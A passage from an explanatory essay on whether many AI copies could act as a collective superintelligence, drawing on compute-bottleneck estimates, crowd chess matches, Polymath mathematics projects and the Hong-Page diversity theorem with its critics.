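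It is uncertain how steeply AI research gets harder. Under steady growth, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency across every part of the process improves either 3.5-fold or tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, the first figure gives a ratio of about 1.1 and the second about 2.1. At the higher ratio, each doubling of research effort eventually brings more than two doublings of efficiency.

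### The dispute over chips for experiments

Genewein and colleagues limit their reply to the thinking part of research, since artificial researchers still have to run experiments. Experiments in AI research often involve training a model, which takes many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development computing power for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments.

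Suppose each important experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, and a developer has 100,000 chips to spare. It can run 100 experiments at a time, or 5,200 a year, whether it has 200 researchers or a million. A million researchers would plan the experiments more carefully and learn more from each one, but they could not run more of them. And if AI researchers run on chips the developer could have used for experiments, adding more of them reduces the number of experiments.

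Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' thinking. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so many AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with existing chips. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the leading edge. In that model the two are strong complements, so additional researchers achieve little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research computing and wages are limited.

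Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, later called these findings inconclusive. The industry's history makes the question hard to settle because staff and chips grew together. The leading developers' staffs grew two- to threefold a year, while industry-wide AI chip capacity grew about 3.3-fold. Nobody has observed a laboratory with a thousand times the researchers and the same chips. A company could test the question more directly by giving some research teams extra AI labor and others extra chips, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomized trials.

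Even if chips were plentiful, tasks that only people can do might slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this problem, leaving aside shortages of chips for experiments. Its tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. Extra copies help only in the first way. If people had to do a tenth of the work themselves, one step at a time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold until models became able to take over some of that tenth.

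AI may also speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two processes that both use computing power, where AI helps improve only one. If both use the same amount at first, cutting the use of the one AI improves almost to zero only about doubles the efficiency of the whole system. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new kinds of model. Progress would then come in spurts that stall when the parts AI can't yet improve account for most of the computing.

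Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or training chips if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a gain of 15 percent per point would multiply productivity by 4, compared with 2.4 for a gain of 9 percent. The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon, because the gain per point has been rising. The estimate is also based on engineers who work with AI tools, and a collective that ran the research by itself could do much better or much worse.

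## What mass collaborations of human experts show

A collective superintelligence would have to solve problems that its best members could not solve alone in any reasonable time. People have tried small versions of this since the 1990s by inviting anyone interested to work on one hard problem over the internet. The best-documented attempts are in chess and mathematics, where people can usually tell afterwards whether a move or a proof was good.

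### Chess crowds against a champion

On June 21, 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, began a game on Microsoft's gaming website against a World Team that chose its moves by open vote. Kasparov moved every other day. Microsoft had recruited four young players as coaches, and each recommended a reply. Voters then had 18 hours to choose, according to Krush and Regan (1999) in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

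Few members of the crowd influenced the play. Microsoft (1999) counted more than 3 million visitors to the site, and over 50,000 people joined the World Team. In *The Kasparov-World Match*, Marko and Haworth (1999) estimated that about 5,000 people voted, of whom 90 to 95 percent saw only the coaches' recommended moves. The other few hundred used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 became regular and respected analysts. Several grandmasters contributed, including Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship during the game.

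Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, connected the analysts to the voters. She found a new tenth move, checked it with her trainers and posted it on the bulletin board. It won the vote narrowly, and Kasparov later called it a great move. Krush then kept a tree of the variations that people had analyzed, with the refutations they had found, so that analysts could avoid repeating one another's work and voters could see reasons for her choices. When Khalifman found a subtle 18th move, for example, Krush recommended it, and it won by 43 percent to 35 although the other three coaches preferred something else.

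The World Team played every move Krush recommended from move 10 to move 50. Kasparov claimed that he had been playing her management team, SmartChess, rather than the World Team, and Krush replied that her recommendations depended on many other people. In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks it more likely that she was at the center of the team's coordination and so best understood what the whole team had found. Some of the other players were stronger, but they knew less about one another's ideas.

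The game ended in a dispute. On move 51 Krush's recommendation lost the vote, and somebody claimed to have rigged it. Microsoft said this was impossible, but another participant, Martin Sims, then showed it could be done by single-handedly giving 5 percent of the vote on move 53 to a move that threw away the queen. On move 58 Krush's recommendation reached the site too late. A Microsoft spokesman told the technology site Slashdot that she had sent it at 12:20 p.m. but that it had arrived after 4, when the company usually had nobody available to update the site. Voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. In protest the team voted to give away its queen, and Microsoft threw out that vote because of ballot stuffing.

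The late email probably made no difference to the result. Marko and Haworth found that the game was already lost in theory after move 54, which Krush had recommended. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a move that would have held the draw, but the group rejected it because it trusted Krush, who had usually been right. Kasparov also had help from two grandmasters at times, and he later said that he had been reading the World Team's public discussion.

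Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked chess player, played against a crowd of Chess.com members in 2025. The site wrote in *Announcing*, its notice of the match, that he would "almost definitely" win by a wide margin. The crowd had 24 hours to vote on each move, and five strong players coached them. The game ended in a draw after 32 moves and six weeks. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that 143,000 people cast 508,000 votes, an average of about 16,000 votes a move, or one participant in nine.

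The crowd came close to a losing mistake on move five, when 35 percent of voters chose a move that would have given away a piece for nothing. That move fell only 700 votes short of being played. Carlsen thought he had a small advantage after the opening but said the crowd then gave him no chances. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) credited the draw to solid, accurate play by the voters and their advisers.

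A year earlier, the former champion Viswanathan Anand had checkmated a crowd of about 70,000. *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* described plans for more regular coaching than in that game, so the crowd's better result against Carlsen may owe more to the coaches than to the extra 73,000 players. Carlsen's game also used a format that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, which made memorized openings useless. Free phone programs now play better than Carlsen, so no one can be sure how much of the crowd's analysis came from people.

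Crowds have done well in these games without beating a champion. Anatoly Karpov won easily against internet voters in 1996. According to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, Carlsen drew such a game in 2002, when he was 11, and beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. Including the games against Kasparov and Anand and the 2025 draw, the crowds have four losses and two draws. Most of the voters would have lost to any of these champions within an hour, so organizing them improved their play a great deal. It brought them up to about the level of the best individual, which a small group of grandmasters might have reached without them.

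### Mathematics in public

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible, and invited readers to try it on the density Hales-Jewett theorem. The theorem concerns strings of equal length made from the digits 1, 2 and 3. Replacing every x in a pattern such as 1x3x with 1, then with 2, then with 3 gives the strings 1131, 1232 and 1333, which form a "line". According to the theorem, for any positive percentage, however small, if the strings are long enough, any collection that includes at least that percentage of them must contain a line.

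In 2009, Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite people to look for a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991 using ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Gowers asked people to post short comments with single ideas, even half-formed ones, and discouraged them from working alone at length. He and Michael Nielsen reported in Nature later that year that 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, totaling 170,000 words. By then Gowers believed they had a proof. The group, which called the project Polymath1, later published it under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

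Only 27 people took part. Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analyzed the comments in 2011 and found that a small percentage of participants wrote most of the material, although almost everyone contributed something influential. They also found that leadership was important. The leaders, Gowers and Terence Tao, had both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 70 million apart. Tao organized Polymath8 to lower that bound. Different specialists could improve separate stages of Zhang's proof, and participants could measure their progress by a single number. Between June and late July the project lowered the bound to 4,680. In November James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, announced a bound of 600, using a different and simpler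 method that Tao had also found independently. Polymath8 adopted the new method, with Maynard's help, and reached 246 the next year.

The group reduced Zhang's bound about 15,000-fold and Maynard reduced the group's only about eightfold, but these ratios are a poor measure of who did the harder work. Zhang had not tried to make his number small, so any competent specialist could have made much of the early improvement. A dozen specialists made it in weeks, when one might have taken a year or more. Both changes of method came from people working alone.

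Polymath5 began in 2010 and stalled before settling a conjecture by Paul Erdős about infinite lists of +1s and −1s. The conjecture concerns the totals obtained by adding entries at regular steps, such as positions 3, 6, 9 and so on, and stopping at any point. Erdős conjectured that no infinite list can keep all such totals, for every step size, within a fixed limit. The participants found a finite list of 1,124 entries whose totals never went beyond 2 in either direction. They also showed that a proof for a more regular kind of sequence would be enough, but then they ran out of ideas and drifted away.

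Tao completed the proof in 2015 by combining the group's simplification with new results by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. Uwe Stroinski, a reader of Tao's blog, had suggested a possible connection. One of the necessary tools didn't exist yet in 2010, so more participants would have helped only if some of them had invented it.

### Twenty-two million questions

Tao's Equational Theories Project, which started in September 2024, covered many more questions. They concerned magmas, which are sets of objects with a rule for combining any two of the objects into one. The rule may obey laws, such as the commutative law, under which the order of the two objects makes no difference. There are 4,694 laws that use the rule at most four times. For every pair of these laws, the participants wanted to know whether obeying the first forces a magma to obey the second, which makes 22,028,942 questions.

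Earlier Polymath projects depended on people to read and combine the contributions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, write that this clearly would not have worked for millions of results. One person checking a result every minute without a break would have needed about 42 years. They therefore required everyone to submit mathematics in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, so that the organizers could accept work from strangers or programs without having to trust them. The Busy Beaver Challenge, another public project, had used formal verification in a similar way to settle a question about 180 million simple computing machines.

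The participants answered the last question on April 14, 2025. About 37 percent of the implications, or 8.2 million, were true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, and automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by themselves, could prove them all. The rest followed by combining others, since if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Programs also ruled out most of the false implications by finding magmas that obeyed the first law but not the second.

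About two dozen false implications needed special constructions to disprove. The hardest took several people several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The participants also studied the implications for finite magmas only, where they could not settle one implication and its mirror image despite extensive efforts. Bolan and colleagues suspect that this implication is false, but most of their techniques don't work on it.

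The paper has 34 authors, so this was again a small group, but programs multiplied the number of questions it could settle. The programs helped much less with the few questions that needed a new idea, and those took up a large part of the seven months. A million extra theorem provers would have settled the easy questions sooner but might have had little effect on the finishing date.

### Nielsen's account of the successes

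Nielsen's 2011 book *Reinventing Discovery* draws on the Kasparov game, Polymath1 and open-source software to explain why some of these projects worked. He thought a collaboration should divide its problem into small pieces, so that people can help without committing months or understanding everything. For example, an analyst could examine one line of play after Kasparov's 35th move, and a Polymath participant could post an example that ruled out somebody else's idea.

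Small pieces help because expertise is very specific. Krush was a much weaker player than Kasparov, but she had studied the position after his tenth move for more than a week and probably knew it better than he did. Nielsen calls this "microexpertise". In a large enough group, someone is likely to have the rare knowledge that a particular step needs. A good collaboration directs that person's attention to the step at the right time, so matches that would otherwise depend on a lucky encounter at a conference happen regularly.

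Nielsen compares the way ideas prompt further ideas in a group to a nuclear chain reaction. If each idea prompts 0.9 others on average, one idea leads to about ten altogether and the discussion dies out. If each prompts 1.1, the discussion can keep growing until the participants run out of time or knowledge. A modest increase in the number or variety of members could push the average above one and allow the group to solve a problem that a slightly smaller group would never have solved. This is the best reason in his account to think that adding people can let a group solve harder problems as well as work faster.

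The members also need a shared way to tell good contributions from bad. Mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct, but people who disagree about politics often can't agree on what would settle the matter. Nielsen cites experiments from the 1980s by Garold Stasser and William Titus, who gave group members partly different facts about candidates for student president. The groups often failed to choose the best candidate because they mostly discussed the facts that everyone already had. Without a good method for weighing evidence, adding members can just reinforce what the group already believes.

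The Equational Theories Project supports this part of the account best, since Lean settles every dispute about whether a proof is valid. The World Team's chess game supports it less well. Everyone now agrees which 54th move would have drawn, but nobody could establish it in the 18 hours available, so the voters relied on reputation. Marko and Haworth blamed most of the team's problems on poor planning and communication, including the lack of an official link between the analysts and the voters.

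Polymath5 stalled even though it had many of the same participants as Polymath1, similar rules and the same standard of proof. Gil Kalai's 2015 project on sunflowers, a problem about overlapping sets, also stopped without a solution, and four researchers working outside it made the breakthrough in 2019. Nielsen's conditions therefore look necessary, or at least very helpful, but they don't guarantee success. The members also have to know, or be able to invent, what the problem requires.

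### Group intelligence and team size

In a 2010 study in Science, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have something like general intelligence. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them varied tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 percent of the differences. The average intelligence of a group's members and the intelligence of its smartest member predicted this factor only weakly. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking more equally.

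Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged this in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' IQ scores explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and that taking turns made no detectable difference. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people. They found the common factor again, and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill.

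The disagreement affects how an AI developer should try to improve a collective. If Bates and Gupta are right, the surest way is to improve each copy, while if Woolley is right, the developer could gain a lot by organizing its existing copies better. But the groups studied had at most five members and worked for a few hours, so neither side has evidence about thousands of experts working for years.

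In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analyzed 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one as disruptive if later work cited it without also citing its sources, as though it had replaced them, and as developing if later work cited both. Large teams mostly developed existing ideas, while small teams were more likely to disrupt them. A paper with one author was as likely as a paper with five to be among the most cited, but 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive.

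The pattern also held within the same person's work across teams of different sizes, so it isn't only that unusual people prefer to work alone. It may still partly reflect the kind of project, because a scientist joins a large team when the job needs one. The score is also flawed, because a longer reference list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the score, and large teams tend to cite more.

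Even if the finding is right, large teams can still do some work that small teams can't. In 2015 the teams running the two largest experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint paper measuring the Higgs boson's mass, with more than 5,000 authors. No team of five could have built and run those detectors. The owner of a million copies of an AI system could also split them into 200,000 teams of five, each following a different idea, provided that the teams did think of different ideas.

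### What carries over to AI copies

Case studies overstate how well collaboration works, because projects that fail often leave behind only a blog thread rather than a paper. The Polymath projects are unusually informative because they were all public and numbered from the start, including several that missed their goal. Nobody has kept a similar list of all online collaborations, so we don't know how often they succeed.

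If leaders did most of the work, these projects are weaker evidence that large numbers help than their participant counts suggest. The chess game "against 50,000 people" depended on perhaps 20, and Polymath1 on a few professionals, including two Fields medalists. But an AI developer, unlike Gowers, can copy its best worker. A group of 27 copies of a model as good as Tao would have no weak members, and a model as good as Krush could read every message on the bulletin board at any hour. So the importance of leaders may favor a centralized collective, provided that its model is as good as the leaders were. Copies of a median-level model would be more like the voters in the chess game.

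Human groups also bring together people with different training and interests. Khalifman, Krush and Bacrot each saw something that the others missed, and Polymath8's members came from different specialties. It is unclear whether copies of one model would have this diversity. A single copy may know far more than any participant in these projects, so a collective might need less microexpertise from its other members, but it would still need one of them to think of the unusual idea.

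Copies of a model have their clearest advantage in communication. A person would need about 12 hours to read Polymath1's 170,000 words without stopping to think about the mathematics. A model that reads 60 times as fast would need 12 minutes. Many of the volunteers had jobs, and those who missed a few days could hardly catch up, whereas copies could all follow the whole discussion and continue it full time. This might allow a far larger group to stay above Nielsen's threshold, but Polymath5 would still have lacked the tool it needed unless the copies could invent it.

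### How to tell a higher ceiling from a faster pace

None of these projects had a control group, so nobody knows whether Krush and four grandmasters would have done better without the voters, or whether Gowers would have found the elementary proof alone in five years. If Gowers would have, Polymath1 only saved time.

A fair test would give groups of different sizes the same total working time on the same unsolved problems. With 1,000 working days for each problem, one expert would have about four years, ten experts would have 100 days, and a hundred would have ten. The organizers would need to choose the problems in advance, assign the experts at random, and publish every failure. If all the groups eventually solved the same problems, adding experts would have only sped up the work. If the groups of a hundred solved problems that the single experts didn't, collaboration would have expanded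 the range of problems experts could solve. The single experts would also need extra years on the problems they missed, to check whether they only needed more time.

Comparing one expert with groups of different sizes on the same problem is almost impossible, because few experts would accept the assignment and nobody can attempt a problem afresh after seeing the solution. With AI it is practical, because a researcher can reset the copies, give one copy a very long budget, and then give the same total number of tokens to ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand copies working together. Using problems whose answers Lean can check would keep a group's poor choice among its answers from hiding what it had found. The test should also include a newer, more capable model with the same computing budget. If adding copies of the older model stops helping and the newer model solves the remaining problems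 alone, the limit is the quality of the individual model. If adding copies keeps helping on problems that neither model can solve alone, the group can do something that a better single model of that generation cannot.

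## Whether identical copies can think differently enough

The best analysts in the Kasparov game noticed different things, but a million copies of one AI model may all notice the same things and miss the same things. If they do, a large collective will get stuck wherever a single copy would.

The best-known mathematical argument about this concerns people and predates large language models. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) imagined an organization that tests 1,000 job applicants, all of whom score between 60 and 90 percent. It could hire the 20 with the highest scores or pick 20 at random. They gave conditions under which the random 20 solve the organization's problem better, and summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they meant differences in how people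 represent a problem and search for answers. They thought a person's background might influence these differences, but their mathematics doesn't depend on it.

### The theorem

In Hong and Page's model, a problem is a finite set X of possible solutions, such as designs for a gasoline engine, with a function V that gives each solution a value between 0 and 1. The single best solution, x*, has the value 1. A problem solver φ starts from a solution x, searches in a fixed way and stops at a solution φ(x). A solver's ability is the average value of its stopping points, E(V; φ, ν), where ν gives the probability of each starting point. Every starting point has a nonzero probability, and ν is the same for all solvers.

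Hong and Page make five assumptions about the solvers:

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| A search never ends at a worse solution than it began with | V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x |
| A solver that has stopped gets no further by searching again | φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) for every x |
| The problem is difficult, so no solver reaches the best solution from every start | for every φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ x* |
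| The solvers are diverse, so at every solution except the best, some solver would move on | for every x ≠ x* there is a φ with φ(x) ≠ x |
| One solver has a higher average than all the others | the φ with the highest E(V; φ, ν) is unique |

The organization draws solvers independently from a pool, using a probability distribution μ that gives every solver some chance of being drawn, so the same solver can come up many times. A group can get stuck only at a solution where every member would stop. This is true, for example, if the members take turns and each starts where the previous one stopped.

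Hong and Page proved that under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that N₁ randomly chosen solvers do better together than the N₁ individually best solvers from a random group of N.

### Why the best group becomes a set of copies

The proof first shows that a large random group finds the best solution. Let m be the probability of drawing the least likely solver. At any solution other than x*, at least one solver in the pool would move on, so a single draw misses every such solver with probability at most 1 − m. The probability that n draws all miss is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Since X is finite, a large enough random group will almost certainly get stuck only at x*, so its average performance approaches 1.

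In a long series of N draws, the best solver, φ*, comes up about μ(φ*) × N times. If N is at least 2N₁/μ(φ*) and large enough, φ* comes up more than N₁ times, so the group of the best N₁ solvers is made up entirely of copies of φ*. These copies do exactly as well as one, because φ* gets no further by starting again from where it stopped. Because the problem is difficult, one solver's average falls short of 1 by some fixed amount. A large enough random group comes closer to 1 than that.

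Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) illustrates the proof with a die. Each face represents a different solver, and the solver on face 1 is the best. Fifty throws give a random group of fifty, which has about a 99.9 percent chance of including all six solvers and so all their methods. Ten thousand throws land on face 1 about 1,667 times, so the best fifty of those 10,000 are all copies of the same solver and share one method.

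Hong and Page acknowledged that exact copies appear only because they made X finite to simplify the proof. In a more general version, they wrote, the best solvers become similar but not identical.

### The search on a ring

Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had an ordered list of three different step lengths, such as (1, 4, 11). A solver with that list looked one point ahead and moved there if the value was higher, then did the same for four points ahead and for eleven, repeating the list until no step led to a higher value. With step lengths of up to 12 there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers, and with lengths of up to 20 there are 6,840.

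Hong and Page ranked all the solvers by their average score and compared a group of the best with a group chosen at random. In each group, the solvers took turns until none could improve on the current point. They measured the diversity of two solvers as the share of positions in which their lists differed. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

| Group | Score of the best solvers | Score of random solvers | Diversity of the best | Diversity of the random |
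|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random groups beat the groups of the best solvers each time, by only one to three points. The lead shrank when the groups grew from 10 to 20 solvers, because a larger group of the best has to be more varied.

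Ability varied very little in this simulation. In one typical run, the best solver working alone scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3. The random group therefore gave up about a point and a half of average ability for its variety. An employer could learn little from this result about whether to hire people who are much worse at the job.

### Thompson's attack and the replies

Thompson, a mathematician, argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has four solutions with the values 1, 2, 2 and 3. At each of the two tied solutions some solver moves on, as the diversity assumption requires, but only to the other tied solution, so the group never reaches the best one. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes this. But in her view the theorem then adds little to its assumptions, which already imply that all the solvers together always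 find the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't.

She also thought the theorem had no bearing on hiring. The numbers N and N₁ generally have to be much larger than the number of different solvers, so an employer would need many clones of each applicant. The simulation doesn't support the theorem either, because it breaks the diversity assumption. If the highest point on the ring isn't within reach of the second-highest, every solver that reaches the second-highest gets stuck there. With 2,000 random points and steps of up to 20, the highest point is within reach only about 1 percent of the time.

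Finally, Thompson doubted that diversity explained the simulation's results. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm. When she built groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, they scored below the median of 200 random groups.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) describes the replies to Thompson. Page showed in 2015 that the problem with ties was easy to work around. Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points did little damage to how political theorists use the theorem, which is mainly to support the idea that a varied group can outperform its best members. This idea is more modest than the claims Thompson was objecting to, which included Page's remark that the theorem was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

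When Grim and colleagues also repeated the simulation with groups of nine, the random group beat the best group on 97.6 percent of 1,000 rings. They disagreed with Thompson about why the random group won. Hong and Page's measure treats the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead counted how many different step lengths a group had across its members. Groups they designed to include as many step lengths as possible did significantly better than random ones. Daniel Singer developed this argument in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019).

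On one of their rings, the nine best solvers all used steps of 4 and 12, and together they covered only five of the twelve possible step lengths. Nine random solvers would cover about eleven on average.

### Problems where expertise wins

Grim and colleagues raised a more serious problem with applying the result to experts. On Hong and Page's ring, neighboring points have unrelated values, so a solver that does well on one ring does no better than others on the next. They suggest that such a solver is lucky, and that an expert is someone whose skill carries over to new problems of the same kind.

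They smoothed the ring to model expertise, setting random values only at scattered points and joining them with straight lines, which created slopes to climb. Solvers that did well on one smooth ring now tended to do well on others. Nearly all the best solvers had a step of 1, which climbs a slope, and on smoother rings they also had a step of 12, which jumps over a valley. When the set points were more than about four positions apart on average, groups of the best solvers beat random groups. The lead was clear but small, for example 0.760 to 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the average gap was six.

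With an average gap of eight, random groups regained the lead over groups of the best solvers once solvers could use steps of up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups won when the longest step was at least three times the average gap. Larger group sizes also favored random groups, while smaller sizes favored groups of the best solvers.

A language model that does well on one mathematics test usually does well on the next, so language models are more like the experts on the smooth ring than the lucky solvers on the rough one. This is a reason not to replace a strong model with a mixture of weak ones. But open research problems may allow a very wide range of approaches, which favors variety, and no one knows how to measure how smooth an unsolved problem is.

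Later critics were harsher than Grim and colleagues. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argued that the probability theory in the theorem's proof is unnecessary because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Starting from different assumptions, he also proved a theorem in which ability beats diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

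A group that searches together can get stuck only where all its members would, so a member that searches exactly as the others do adds nothing, however able it is. This modest claim follows from the definitions, without the theorem. Neither the theorem nor the simulation shows how much ability to give up for a given gain in variety.

The model also assumes that every solver recognizes a better solution when shown one. It therefore applies to problems whose answers can be checked, and not to questions that a group has to settle by voting.

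### How copies can differ

Thompson's objection about clones doesn't apply to AI, because a developer can run fifty copies of its best model. She also criticized the assumption that several copies of a solver do no better than one. Ten copies of an algorithm for painting a house would all paint the same wall, she wrote, whereas ten people probably wouldn't. AI copies are more like the people, since their owner can assign each one a different wall. Dividing the work saves time, but it doesn't help with a step that no copy can do.

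To get past such a step, the copies have to approach it differently, which they can do in several ways even though they start with the same parameters. The simplest is random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same prompt may choose different first words and continue differently from there. But an idea to which the model gives almost no probability will almost never appear, however many copies are run.

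An owner can also give the copies different instructions, for example telling one to look for a proof and another for a counterexample. Copies that have worked on different projects will have different memories, and copies with different tools can collect different evidence. Further training can specialize some in chemistry and others in law, though they then no longer share all their parameters and are only loosely copies.

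Genewein and colleagues judge that specialization in today's AI collectives is often superficial. It usually comes from giving one general model different prompts, or from general agents dividing up the work, and the resulting gains come mostly from working in parallel. In human organizations, they write, collective intelligence seems to depend on both parallel work and the diversity that specialists bring.

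Hong and Page's paper suggests one advantage of using copies. They noted that people who represent a problem in very different ways may not understand one another's solutions, so a firm may want people with similar representations and different search methods. Copies with different instructions fit this description well, because they have the same internal representations but can search in different ways.

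### Averaging judgments

How much variety matters depends on how the collective uses its members' answers. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, notes that earlier research found diversity more important when groups estimate a quantity, and individual ability more important when they solve difficult technical problems. Groups can estimate a quantity by averaging their members' answers, which works well only if the errors cancel.

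Suppose that n members each make errors that average zero and have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and that any two members' errors have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the group's average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent members would have the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members that the group is worth:

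effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors | 10 members | 1,000 members | 1,000,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If the correlation between copies is r, their effective number can't exceed 1/r, however large the group. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are equivalent to about five independent ones, and expanding the group to a million adds almost nothing. Halving the correlation would double the limit.

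The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of events on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then correlated the errors of each pair of models. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and were about the same without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier research that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At those correlations, even a huge crowd would be equivalent to only three to ten independent people.

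The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference, because errors on yes-or-no questions are correlated even among perfect forecasters. If two people each give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors will always be identical, giving a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 comes from this kind of unavoidable surprise, which averaging can't remove but which isn't a flaw the models share.

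The models' average errors are better evidence of shared flaws. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The 0.77 correlation does not capture this bias, because correlation ignores any constant bias, and averaging the three models' forecasts would not remove it. The Metaculus community's combined forecasts were much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model, though the people could follow the news while the models answered from a short description.

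These models are now old, and newer ones may forecast better without being any less alike. Copies of a single model with the same instructions should make even more similar errors, since they differ only in their random sampling.

### Searching for an answer that can be checked

A search needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognize a correct answer, then n attempts find one with probability

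1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 1 percent, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 63 percent of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always does. A majority vote among the same 1,000 copies would probably fail, because only about ten of them would have the right answer. When answers can be checked, a few correct copies are enough, so shared errors do less harm to a search than to an average.

Adding copies doesn't help when they all share a blind spot, because if s is zero, the chance of success stays zero however many copies try. A model's average success rate doesn't show whether it has such blind spots. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time on every problem has the same average as one that succeeds 2 percent of the time on half the problems and never on the rest. But no number of copies of the second model will solve more than half the problems.

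An owner may have to accept weaker copies in order to remove blind spots. Suppose that copies with identical instructions succeed 2 percent of the time on half the problems and never on the others. Suppose too that varied instructions would make every problem solvable but lower each attempt's chance to 0.5 percent, because some of the instructions are unhelpful. The share of problems solved is then:

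| Attempts per problem | Identical instructions | Varied instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 43% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% |

The owner should give every copy the best instructions when there are few copies, but vary the instructions when there are many, even though this makes the average copy worse. This agrees with Grim and colleagues' finding that varied solvers have more of an advantage in larger groups, and it means that a collective of a million copies has the most to gain from diversity. But the numbers assume that varied instructions let some copies solve the problems in the model's blind spots, which nobody has established. If the model can't solve those problems whatever its instructions, varying the instructions only lowers its chances on the rest.

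### How alike language models are

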